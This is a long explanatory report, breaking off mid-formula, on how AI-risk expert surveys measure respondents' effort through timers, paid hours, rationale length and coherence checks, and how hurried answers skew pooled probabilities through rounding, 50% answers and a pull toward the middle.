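# Measuring the effort behind expert risk estimates

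## Expert risk estimates and what counts as effort

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for numbers, usually probabilities, that data cannot supply. Several research groups now use it to ask AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters how fast AI will advance and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The groups usually publish the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size.

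The work behind those answers varies a great deal. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told AI researchers that the survey would take around 15 minutes and that their "current best guesses" would do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 44 minutes for each of its monthly surveys. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists and others spent 8 hours on average answering questions about growth and jobs. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), 22 people who disagreed about AI risk argued for eight weeks. The median participant worked 31 hours in the group more worried about AI and 80 hours in the sceptical group.

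The medians from all four groups appear in print as single percentages. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median economist expects annual growth of 2.5%. In the debate project, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and the median worried participant ended at 20%. A reader who sees one of these figures in a news story can't tell whether people spent half a minute or two working weeks on it.

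Comparing hours with probabilities across these studies can't isolate the effect of effort, because the studies also differ in their participants and questions, and in the events and dates those questions covered. Rosenberg and colleagues also picked their two groups because the groups already disagreed.

### What a stated probability means

A subjective probability is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. One way to define the number is through bets. Someone whose probability for an event is 5% should be indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if the event happens and one that pays the same prize if they draw the only red ball from an urn of twenty. The number describes one person's knowledge, so two people can give different numbers for the same event without either making an arithmetic error. Each person's probabilities for a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes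 must still add up to 100%.

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires or car crashes by counting past cases, with little need for anyone's judgment, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) survey AI researchers because they know the technology and have watched it progress, but caution that these experts may lack skill at forecasting it. AI Impacts, which runs the same series of surveys, argues more generally that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on a guess about its effects. It adds that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts also calls the results rough estimates, and would rather see them prompt dedicated analysis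 than have people act on the exact figures.

Some researchers doubt that experts should be asked for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. If you know that one face has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, and that two numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility, may express it better than one.

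The die also helps to show why effort might matter. Working on a question is like looking at the die's hidden faces. A person who has looked at none of the three hidden faces knows of one star and might count half of the hidden faces as stars, which gives 2.5/6, or 42%. A person who has looked at two of them and found one star knows of two stars and might count the last face as half a star, which also gives 2.5/6. Both might answer 40%, but the second answer rests on more evidence and can change less as the remaining faces are revealed.

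### From many answers to one number

Pooling means combining many people's estimates into one. The median, already described, depends only on the order of the answers around the middle. The mean is their sum divided by their count. A third method first converts each probability p to its log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

then averages the L values and converts the result back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). On this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%, so differences among very small probabilities count for as much as differences among larger ones.

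In an invented example, five people give different answers to one question about the risk of catastrophe: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%. The mean is 56.11 / 5, or 11.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the 50% answer. The five log-odds are −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and 0, and their average of −4.73 converts back to 0.87%. The same answers therefore give a risk of about one in nine when averaged as probabilities, but less than one in a hundred when averaged as log-odds. The table also includes three small changes to the answers.

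| Answers | Median | Mean | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 50% | 1% | 11.2% | 0.87% |
| The 50% becomes 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.56% |
| The 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 11.2% | 0.35% |
| The person who said 50% drops out | 0.55% | 1.5% | 0.27% |

A careless high answer can greatly distort a mean, as a careless low one can an average of log-odds. An answer of exactly 0% is even worse for the log-odds method because its log-odds are minus infinity, so the analyst has to delete it or replace it with a small positive number. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, but it does change when people leave the sample, and it would change if most of the hurried respondents' answers were on one side of it.

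Real answers vary at least as widely as the invented ones. At the start of the debate project, the eleven sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%. Their mean was 0.54%, more than five times the median of 0.1%.

Medians have their own defect, which is that they may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. The means are 33%, 37% and 30%, which add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues use medians for most of their results, but for this reason they use means for scenario questions.

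### Four formats

In a one-off survey, many people each answer a fixed list of questions once, on their own. The best-known example on AI is the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in the fall of 2023.

The organisers of a standing panel question the same people at intervals and can repeat an old question, as happened with Murphy's panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They can then track how each person's answers change, which may help them tell real updating from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

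In a forecasting tournament, people answer many questions over weeks or months, and the organisers reward accuracy, good arguments or both. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both specialists in AI and other dangers and superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments.

A Delphi study runs in several rounds, in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

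The format does not determine how hard anyone works. The economics survey and the survey that promised to take 15 minutes were both one-off surveys. The debate project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents state each other's case and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds, so it fits none of the four formats.

### Effort, and things easily mistaken for it

Effort is the work a respondent puts into an answer during a study. It has at least three parts, which can vary independently.

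The obvious measure of effort is time, though the total for a whole study is a poor guide to the time spent on any one estimate. Murphy's monthly surveys contain five or six questions, so 44 minutes per survey leaves about eight minutes for each question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested spending about ten minutes on each of 33 quick forecasts and about an hour on each of four deeper ones. Much of the remaining time in that weeks-long study went to reading, written discussion and video calls.

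Engagement with arguments means reading other people's reasons, answering them and being able to restate them. Time spent doesn't measure this, because one respondent may spend an hour extending a favourite trend line while another spends an hour on the best case against her own view. In the debate project, participants set out the other side's best arguments as a direct check on engagement.

The last part is checking and revising. Suppose a respondent gives a 25% chance to rapid AI progress, a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is not. Her overall probability of catastrophe should then be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, which is 4%. If she has written 12%, at least one of her numbers is not what she believes. Changing the 25% alone cannot fix this, because 12% is higher than both conditional figures. Karger and colleagues ran similar tests on every participant's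 forecasts and went back to people whose answers failed so that they could correct them. A respondent can also do this calculation unprompted in under a minute, and it may improve her answer more than another hour of reading would.

Effort is different from expertise, and hours of work can narrow a gap in expertise without closing it. The sceptics in the debate project spent a median of 80 hours on it, but one of them wrote that a question on computing costs was "completely outside of my area of expertise".

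Prior thought is the work a respondent did on the question before the study began. It is the hardest of these to separate from effort, because it can substitute for effort during the study. The 2022 survey form has two questions about prior thought, one on the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task and one on the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options run from "very little" to "a great deal", each with an example, such as being unable to remember thinking about the matter. In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents chose the top option for social impacts. Fifteen minutes may be enough for them to write down a view that took years to form, but someone who has never considered the matter has to do all their thinking in that time, and can spend only part of it on the extinction question.

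Motivation affects effort but is distinct from it. Murphy and colleagues pay experts a flat $166.67 for each completed survey, which rewards finishing. Karger and colleagues paid theirs $100 an hour for between five and ten self-reported hours, which gave participants some reason to report more hours, up to the cap. Temperament can also affect effort. In the summary of its debate project, the Forecasting Research Institute observes that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and suggests that they may be more conscientious. If so, giving more weight to experts who worked longer would partly mean giving more weight to conscientious people, who in this sample tended to give low estimates of the risk.

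Finally, confidence is how sure a person is of an answer. Murphy and colleagues measure it separately by asking each expert, on many questions, for a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a central forecast. The gap between the two percentiles shows how wide a range the expert takes seriously. A narrow gap may come from long study or from never having considered how one could be wrong, and hard work can widen the gap.

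Response time can be a misleading guide to the quality of an estimate. Suppose two people are asked for the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a question much like one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A researcher who has written on the subject for a decade enters 4% after twenty seconds. A newcomer spends two hours estimating how many people a runaway system might kill, arrives at 3% of the world's population, and enters 3%. He has given the share of people killed instead of a probability. The two answers look similar, and any rule that gives slower answers more weight than faster ones would give his more weight.

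That leaves three questions for anyone who relies on these estimates. The first is whether a study can measure effort at all, since timing the answers would leave out a decade of prior thought and count two hours of confusion as effort. The second is whether more effort changes people's estimates, and whether it makes them more accurate. The third is whether readers should discount, reweight or simply accept a median of hurried answers.

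## How studies measure effort

Researchers can't directly observe how much thought survey respondents give their answers, so they record something that usually accompanies it, such as minutes spent on a page or words typed, as a proxy for effort. The two projects with the fullest records use different proxies. Murphy and colleagues use software to time the people on their monthly panel, while Karger and colleagues paid the experts and superforecasters in their economics survey according to the hours they reported working. Both teams also asked for written reasons and checked whether each person's numbers were consistent with one another.

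### Minutes on the page

The panel's timer runs while the survey window is active on a respondent's device. It stops when the respondent leaves the page, even to look up something for a forecast, so Murphy and colleagues treat the recorded time as a likely lower bound. Over the first three monthly surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44, and the median member of the public 29. The organisers had told respondents to expect 30 to 40 minutes. Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in surveys of its own panel of Americans.

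A lower bound is a problem mainly when it falls short by different proportions for different people. An economist might spend 20 minutes on the page and 70 in other browser tabs, reading about electricity demand, while a programmer might work for 45 minutes, all of them on the page. The economist would have worked twice as long as the programmer, but with less than half the recorded time.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. If superforecasters look things up more often than experts, who already know more of the material, the true gap between them is wider than 46 minutes. The panel's organisers reduce the problem by putting past data and background information next to each question. This information also lets people do more in a minute than they could with a bare questionnaire, which is another reason not to compare times across studies.

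Pollsters mostly use response time to find people who answered too fast. Raynes, in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, describes how the polling company Gallup looked for 20 signs of careless answering among 2,220 American adults in the fall of 2025. Gallup recruits its panelists at random, and it compared them with 7,069 people who had signed up with commercial vendors and took a nearly identical survey. Of the randomly recruited panelists, 57% showed none of the 20 signs, compared with 38% of the volunteers. People who sped through the survey or repeatedly picked the same answer (which pollsters call straightlining) tended to fail many of the other checks too. People often failed only the more elaborate statistical checks.

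So speed is a decent sign of general carelessness, at least in an ordinary opinion survey, but it's less clear what it means for forecasts. Gallup judged a flag partly by how many other flags the same people failed, which shows that the flags pick out the same people but not that their answers were wrong. The survey was also short, with a median time of 6.8 minutes, and covered topics such as health, jobs and home ownership. People can correctly say whether they own their home in two seconds. Hardly anyone knows the probability of an AI catastrophe that way, though an expert who settled on a figure years ago can type it just as fast.

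Raynes advises against excluding anyone because of a single flag. Gallup tried seven combinations of flags, and each marked between 1.1% and 2.4% of its panelists as possible problems. Removing such people tends to change the overall estimates little and can introduce bias, so Raynes prefers that researchers run their analysis with and without them. The questionnaire may also cause speeding, since people who began in good faith may rush when the questions are long or unclear. Forecasting questions seem especially likely to have this effect because they come with paragraphs of definitions and rules for deciding the outcome.

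### Reported hours and pay

Self-reported hours can include work that a page timer misses, such as reading papers or building a spreadsheet. Karger and colleagues paid superforecasters $60 an hour and economists and AI professionals $100 an hour, with a minimum of five hours and a maximum of ten for all three groups. Members of the public got a flat $30, which later rose to $40.

With those limits, nobody gains by reporting fewer than five hours or more than ten. If three economists work 3, 8 and 20 hours but report 5, 8 and 10, the average falls from 10.3 hours to 7.7, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks from 17 hours to 5. The reported hours would then lack most of the variation an analyst needs to detect a link between hours and forecasts. There may have been little such misreporting in practice, but it could distort an average based on payment claims.

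A long survey also filters out people who are unwilling to complete it, before anyone measures their effort. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Of 54 superforecasters, 38 (70%) completed it. The team later removed 26 of the 147 experts for not meeting its criteria for economists or AI professionals, which were unrelated to effort. The survey's average of 8 hours therefore describes a small group of experts who were willing to take on a long task. The team reweighted the economists by experience and continent to match the people it had invited, but it had no way to match them on diligence.

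The panel pays a flat fee per survey: $166.67 for experts, $83.33 for superforecasters and $8 for members of the public. At the median recorded times, that comes to about $227, $56 and $17 an hour, or somewhat less if people also worked away from the page. Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the fee, so the fee can't be the main reason they keep working.

Murphy and colleagues add prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales to give people a reason to do more than finish. They caution that large prizes for the top performers can lead people to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first. This might make it hard to distinguish extra effort from exaggeration in the numbers.

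### Length and quality of rationales

A rationale is the written explanation that a respondent gives for a forecast. The panel's members wrote 1.7 million words of rationales over three waves. Experts averaged 92 words per rationale, and 8% of their rationales ran past 200 words, compared with 23% of superforecasters' rationales. Superforecasters also spent longer on the page, which is mild evidence that time and length both reflect effort. Within either group, though, a person who writes more hasn't necessarily thought more.

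A word count catches the respondent who types "seems about right" and moves on, but it underrates people who write tersely. For example, the invented rationale "Two such accidents since 1926, so 2% a year" has only nine words but makes a real argument, deriving a rate from a count of past cases. Another respondent could fill 150 words by restating the background information on the page, and a word count would rate that as about seventeen times as much effort.

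Judging quality avoids that mistake, but the scores then depend partly on the judges' taste. On the panel, people and language models score the rationales. The organisers keep the criteria secret to stop people writing to please the judges, but this also means outsiders can't check whether the judges reward good reasoning or merely fluent prose.

The economics survey also offered prizes for the best rationales: ten of $500 for experts, two of $500 for superforecasters and twenty of $100 for the public. The expert prizes averaged $34 for each of the 147 experts who finished, compared with at least $500 in hourly pay. The prizes probably mattered most to people who already thought they wrote well.

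### Whom the panel excludes

Murphy and colleagues exclude participants for low effort if their surveys took under 15 minutes on average and their rationales averaged under 10 words. Participants must meet both conditions to be excluded. Over the first three waves, this rule removed 2 experts (about 0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%).

A rule based on time alone would have wrongly removed some people who finished quickly because they skipped questions. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, and they may be among the best informed on the panel. A rule based only on how much people write would have removed those who work hard on their numbers but explain them in a phrase. Four invented respondents show how the joint rule, which uses both time and length, treats different habits.

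| Respondent | Average time | Average rationale | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waives questions on her own company's work | 9 minutes | 60 words | No |
| Calculates at length, explains little | 50 minutes | 6 words | No |
| Enters first thoughts with one full sentence each | 6 minutes | 12 words | No |
| Enters first thoughts with a few words each | 6 minutes | 4 words | Yes |

A rule lenient enough to keep the first two people also keeps the third, who spent about one minute per question. Averaging time across waves makes the rule even more lenient. A panelist who spends 40 minutes on one survey and 5 minutes on each of the next two averages 16.7 minutes, so all three sets of answers count, regardless of what she wrote.

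The 15-minute cutoff is about half the public's median time, a third of the experts' and a sixth of the superforecasters'. Members of the public were typically closer to the cutoff, so their higher exclusion rate doesn't mean that they were five times as careless. More than two experts may also have hurried, because the rule removes people who barely took part but would keep almost all of those who were satisficing, that is, giving an answer just good enough to move on.

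Some of the panel's other cleaning steps hide careless answers by correcting or deleting them. One question asked for the best score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model had already scored 19%, and a best score can't fall, so anyone who forecast less had misread the question or ignored the background. The organisers raised such forecasts to 19%. They also deleted forecasts whose percentiles were in the wrong order, such as a 25th percentile above the median. All these steps together affected less than 1% of forecasts. A forecaster who made one of these mistakes could still count at full weight in the median for every other question.

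Some mistakes come from an unclear question. The organisers dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. People may have worked hard on it and still produced useless answers.

The published completion times and exclusions cover only the panel's first three waves, in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, gives neither completion times nor an exclusion rule, so it doesn't show whether the 15-minute rule still applied. The panel's estimates of catastrophe come from the ninth wave. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports them as a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and compares them with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The comparison gives no working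 time for any of these figures, so applying the 44 minutes from 2025 to the panel's 2026 risk estimates would be a guess.

### Coherence checks

The economics survey was well suited to coherence checks, which test whether one person's answers can all be true together, because participants forecast the same outcome in several ways. For annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), for example, each participant gave an overall forecast, a probability for each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress), and a growth forecast for each scenario.

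Karger and colleagues applied seven flags to these answers. Write q for the overall forecast, p with a subscript for the probability of a scenario, and q with a subscript for the forecast in that scenario. Flag 1 starts from the overall forecast that the scenario answers imply,

q_implied = p_slow × q_slow + p_moderate × q_moderate + p_rapid × q_rapid,

and marks the answer if

|q − q_implied| > 5 × |q|.

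Flag 2 marks the answer if q is lower than the lowest of the three scenario forecasts or higher than the highest.

An economist might give the scenarios probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and forecast growth of 2%, 3% and 6% in them. Her implied forecast is then 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 6, or 3.05%. The table shows the results for four different overall forecasts.

| Overall forecast | Distance from 3.05 | Flag 1 limit | Flag 1 | Flag 2 |
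|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.55 | 12.5 | Passes | Passes |
| 6% | 2.95 | 30 | Passes | Passes |
| 8% | 4.95 | 40 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.4% | 2.65 | 2 | Fails | Fails |

The second row is troubling because it passes both flags, even though an overall forecast of 6% hardly fits with a 15% chance of rapid progress. With the limit as printed, Flag 1 catches a positive forecast only when the implied figure is more than six times as large, or far below zero. For some outcomes it can't catch anything. An economist who expects 60% of adults to be in the labour force would be flagged only if the implied figure were above 360% or far below zero, which is impossible for a share of adults.

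Some slack is reasonable because the forecasts are medians, and medians don't average the way means do, so a forecaster can fail to match exactly without making a mistake. If she gives a 51% chance to a world with exactly 2% growth and a 49% chance to a world with exactly 10%, her overall median is 2%, but the weighted average of her two forecasts is 5.9%.

Flag 2 doesn't have this problem. If growth has at least an even chance of being 6% or lower in every scenario, then it has at least an even chance of being 6% or lower overall, so the overall median can't be above 6%. The same reasoning works at the lower end. A person who fails Flag 2 has therefore contradicted herself, provided the scenarios cover every possibility, as the survey intended.

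The other five flags are looser tests of plausibility:

- Flag 3 marks scenario forecasts that neither rise nor fall steadily from slow to rapid progress.
- Flag 4 marks an effect of AI progress in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expect.
- Flag 5 marks an effect that changes direction between 2030 and 2050.
- Flag 6 marks values outside preset bounds, such as annual GDP growth below −2% or above 30%.
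- Flag 7 marks an unemployment rate and three employment shares that add up to more than 100%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can flag reasonable forecasts. They wanted to make sure people meant what they had typed. Flag 4 would be a perverse measure of effort, because it would flag an economist who had carefully worked out an unusual view but not a colleague who copied the conventional one.

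The team emailed the economists, AI professionals and superforecasters whose answers had triggered a flag, explained the check and showed them the flagged answers. It told them they need not change anything that reflected their real beliefs, and offered a further $50 to those who reported spending substantial time on the review. Afterwards, only Flag 2 led to exclusion. If a participant still failed it, the team excluded her forecasts for that outcome and year but kept her other answers. For the main graphs, the team dropped all of a person's forecasts for an outcome if any were missing. The next table shows how many people remained in those graphs.

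| Group | Final sample | Kept for GDP growth | Kept for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 (93%) | 60 (87%) |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 52 | 47 (90%) | 47 (90%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 (92%) | 34 (89%) |
| General public | 401 | 261 (65%) | 226 (56%) |

The last row doesn't prove that the public took less care, because the team never invited members of the public to revise their answers. A typing error that an economist could fix by email was enough to exclude a member of the public. A fair comparison would use the share of each group that failed Flag 2 on the first attempt. The public may well have done worse on that measure too, but we can't tell from the table.

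The medians changed little. Economists' overall forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050, before and after the procedure. Their 2030 forecast under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%. The public's 2050 forecast under rapid progress fell from 5% to 4.5% after more than a third of the sample had gone. The superforecasters' median for the same question fell by the same amount, from 4.5% to 4%, although only three of them had gone. Some of that shift may come from people who revised their answers and stayed.

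These results suggest that contradictions and typing errors did not drive the published medians, but they do much less to rule out low effort in general. A participant who enters 2% for every scenario and 2% overall is coherent, so Flag 2 will not catch him. He may sincerely believe that AI makes no difference to growth, or he may have straightlined to save effort.

### Attention, knowledge and revisions

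An attention check is a question with an obvious required answer, such as an instruction to tick the third box, used to catch people who aren't reading. Gallup left such items out of its test because, as Raynes explains, they burden respondents and can distort the measurements. Passing an attention check also shows very little about effort in a forecasting study, since a person can read every instruction, tick the third box and still give the first probability that comes to mind.

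Karger and colleagues used harder questions. They gave participants five multiple-choice questions about the current state of AI and asked them not to look up the answers. One was about the longest software tasks that AI could complete in more than half of attempts as of August 2025, and the right answer was "a few hours". The quiz measures what people already know, so it comes closer to measuring prior thought than effort. It is also a rough measure, because someone who guesses every answer will get 1.3 of the five right on average, and anyone who ignores the instruction and searches the web will look well informed. Another question was about sales of service robots, which someone could get wrong even after thinking about AI and economic growth for a decade.

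Last, studies commonly record revisions. A changed answer suggests that the expert looked at it again, but it doesn't show how much thought went into the change. The economist who put overall growth at 8%, above all her scenario forecasts, can satisfy Flag 2 by replacing the 8 with a 6, which takes a few seconds and leaves her reasoning as it was. An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous, since she may have reconsidered it and stood by it, or never opened the email.

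When a study repeats a question, a changed answer can reflect either reconsideration or carelessness. In the panel's first wave and again in its eighth, about nine months later, respondents forecast how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' impact on society. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose by only 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants went up and 11% went down by more than a whole level. AI had advanced in those nine months, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But a respondent who typed one careless number in the first wave and another in the eighth would also show a large revision, and a count of revisions would treat it as updating.

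### Answers written by AI

Most of these proxies rely on the assumption that the person who submits an answer also produced it, which has become less safe. Raynes cites concerns from recent research that AI-powered bots may be able to complete online surveys while passing many of the usual quality checks. He adds that people in online forums openly coach each other on gaming surveys for money. He gives no figure for how often either happens. He also argues that panels like Gallup's face less risk, because the company can verify that it has enrolled real people and pays them too little to make cheating attractive.

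Expert panels have the first of those protections, since their organisers invite people by name, but not the second, since they pay fees in the hundreds of dollars. A real expert who asks a chatbot for a first draft is a more likely problem than a bot. She might paste in a 150-word rationale obtained in twenty seconds, and it would look more diligent than the 92-word average. Even if she finished in five minutes, the panel's exclusion rule would keep her, because it removes only people whose times and rationales are both short. The timer wouldn't help much either, because it stops when she leaves the page, whether to read a paper or to consult a chatbot.

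Companies that recruit survey participants have started to sell tools to screen out low-effort responses. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, researchers can have exceptionally fast submissions automatically rejected and replaced with new participants. On an expert survey, this would be a cruder version of the rule that the panel's organisers chose not to use, and it would exclude people who waived questions. Prolific also offers a tool that it says detects AI-generated content with 98.7% precision.

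Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are AI-generated, so it doesn't measure how many AI-generated answers the tool misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are AI-generated and a tool flags 77 answers, 76 of them correctly. Its precision is 76/77, or 98.7%, but it misses 124 of the 200. Precision also depends on how common AI use is. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were AI-generated, the same tool would flag about 7.6 of them and wrongly flag about 1.2 of the others, lowering its precision to 86%. An organiser who threw out every flagged answer would then discard about one honest answer for every six AI-generated ones.

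When experts copy AI forecasts, a survey becomes a worse measure of expert judgment, even if the forecasts are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its September 2026 announcement that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, so a hurried respondent who copies a model's probability may submit a better forecast than he would have made himself. But if 40 of 100 experts submit roughly what the same few models suggest, the median no longer summarises 100 separate judgments, and a long rationale no longer indicates that an expert worked on the question.

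The table sets the ordinary weakness of each proxy beside the effect of AI use.

| Proxy | What it can catch | How it fails | What AI use does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page timer | People who barely read the questions | Misses work done elsewhere and prior thought | The clock stops during a chatbot session, as it does during research |
| Self-reported hours | Work away from the survey page | Pay limits give people reasons to round up or stop counting | Respondents may count time spent prompting, or hours the AI saved them |
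| Rationale length | Empty or token explanations | Penalises terse reasoning and rewards padding | Long text costs almost nothing |
| Rationale quality | Padding and missing arguments | Depends on the judges' taste and favours good writers | Fluent text can hide a lack of thought |
| Coherence checks | Contradictions and typing errors | Identical answers pass, and some checks flag honest dissent | A model can make the numbers consistent |
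| Attention checks | People who aren't reading | Passing requires almost no thought about the forecast | A capable bot may pass |
| Knowledge quiz | Unfamiliarity with the subject | Guessing, looking things up, narrow questions | A model can supply the answers |
| Revisions | Some second looks | Careless answers also change, and careful ones may not | A respondent can swap one model's number for another's |

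## How hurried answers distort probabilities

A short completion time may show that somebody hurried, but not how hurrying affected the answer. Some of the resulting errors are noise, which raises some answers, lowers others, and mostly cancels out when a survey pools hundreds of them. Others are bias, which pushes most answers in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If 2,778 people all overstate a risk, their average will have a small margin of error but still be too high.

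### Good enough to move on

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough, and the survey researcher Jon Krosnick later applied it to questionnaires. On Krosnick's account, a careful respondent works out what the question means, searches her memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the answer format. A mild satisficer takes all these steps less thoroughly. A strong satisficer skips the memory search and the judgment, and looks for an answer that will seem reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard and when the respondent is less able or less motivated to answer it.

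Questions about AI catastrophe are hard for everyone. A respondent who doesn't think them through still has to enter a number, so that number must be based on something else.

A hurried answer is often a round number. A respondent who vaguely feels that the risk is low may type 1%, 5% or 10% without any reason to prefer one of them. In the middle of the scale, this rounding is mostly harmless noise, since a person whose considered answer would be 42% might type 40% or 45%. For small risks, the noise is proportionally much larger, because 1% and 10% may both feel "low" to someone in a hurry.

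Hurried respondents may also copy a number shown with the question, such as the past data beside each question on Murphy's panel. On the FrontierMath question, a forecaster who typed in the existing record of 19% would have got past the cleaning rule. Copying the latest figure amounts to forecasting no change, so on questions like this one it biases the results toward too little progress. If respondents saw a high estimate of risk from an earlier survey, copying it would push the results up instead. An analyst who knows what respondents saw can at least work out the direction of the bias.

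People can also infer a probability from how worried others seem. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey about the chance that bird flu would start to spread efficiently among people. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%. A group of technology experts, who were intelligent but had no special knowledge of flu, gave higher probabilities. The article suggests that they saw how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But the expected death rate among people who caught the disease was 15%, so a 10% chance was enough to justify the concern. A newcomer to AI risk who has read a few alarmed open letters could make the same inference, which would raise his estimate. This explanation of the technology experts' answers is only a best guess, though, and they may have thought hard before getting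 it wrong.

### When 50% means "no idea"

In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, a surprising number of people answer 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to the answer format. Some respondents who had a blank space to fill in wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", the phrase people use in conversation when they have no idea. The blip disappeared when the researchers instead offered a scale with explicit response options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, describe such answers as verbal phrases that look like numbers.

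A later study with a different task, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), fits this explanation. It presented probabilities to 1,202 people in words, numbers or both. Participants who saw numbers were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip than those who saw only words.

When people who have no idea how likely a rare event is answer 50%, they bias the result upward rather than just adding noise, because 50% is far above almost every considered estimate. Suppose 80 people think about a risk, and 45 of them answer 1% while 35 answer 10%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 4.9%. If another 20 people have no idea and answer 50%, the mean of all 100 answers rises to 14%. The median rises to 10%, because the middle answers now come from the group that said 10%.

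Deleting every 50% answer would create a new error, because some people mean it. A few AI researchers, for example, think the chance of catastrophe is about even. But *What can we learn from the fifties?* argues that some 50s are probably uninformative, and that treating them like any other answer will bias the totals. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, look for ways to correct this known bias after the fact by redistributing the surplus 50s over the rest of the scale.

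Changing the answer format seems better than either, since it removed the blip at 50% without requiring anyone to think harder. This is a reason not to blame every 50% on laziness. If the form offers no other way to say "I don't know", someone who has thought about a question for an hour and still has no idea is left with the same answer as someone who hasn't thought about it at all.

### The pull toward the middle

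Writing 50% outright is an extreme case. Perhaps more often, a respondent has some idea of the answer, doesn't quite trust it, and reports a number closer to 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023) studied this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, using experiments with more than 3,000 people. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether she has given the best answer she could, given what she knows. It differs from uncertainty about the event, since someone can be unsure how a fair coin will land but completely sure that the chance of heads is 50%.

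In one experiment, a computer chose between two bags of red and blue balls. The 500 participants knew how likely the computer was to choose each bag and the mix of colours in it. The computer then drew one, three or five balls from the chosen bag, and the participants stated the probability that it had chosen a particular bag. This probability can be calculated exactly, so Enke and Graeber could measure each participant's error. On the next screen, participants said how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of their own.

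Participants expressed at least some doubt about 93% of their answers. The more doubt they expressed, the more they overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. When the correct answer rose by 10 percentage points, the answers of people with no doubt rose by about 7 points on average, while those of people with 50% doubt rose by about 5.

A second task was closer to real forecasting. Enke and Graeber asked 1,000 people for the chance that a $100 investment in the American stock market would be worth less than a certain amount a year later, and compared the answers with historical frequencies. Again, people with more doubt gave answers closer to 50%.

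To test whether difficulty causes this pull, the researchers made some problems harder without changing the correct answers. For example, they replaced 10% in a lottery with (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%. In the task with the bags, similar expressions raised people's doubt by 48% and pushed their answers further toward the middle. This is the best evidence that the pull comes from trouble with the problem and not just from a trait of doubtful people.

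A simple model describes it:

reported p = λ × belief + (1 − λ) × default

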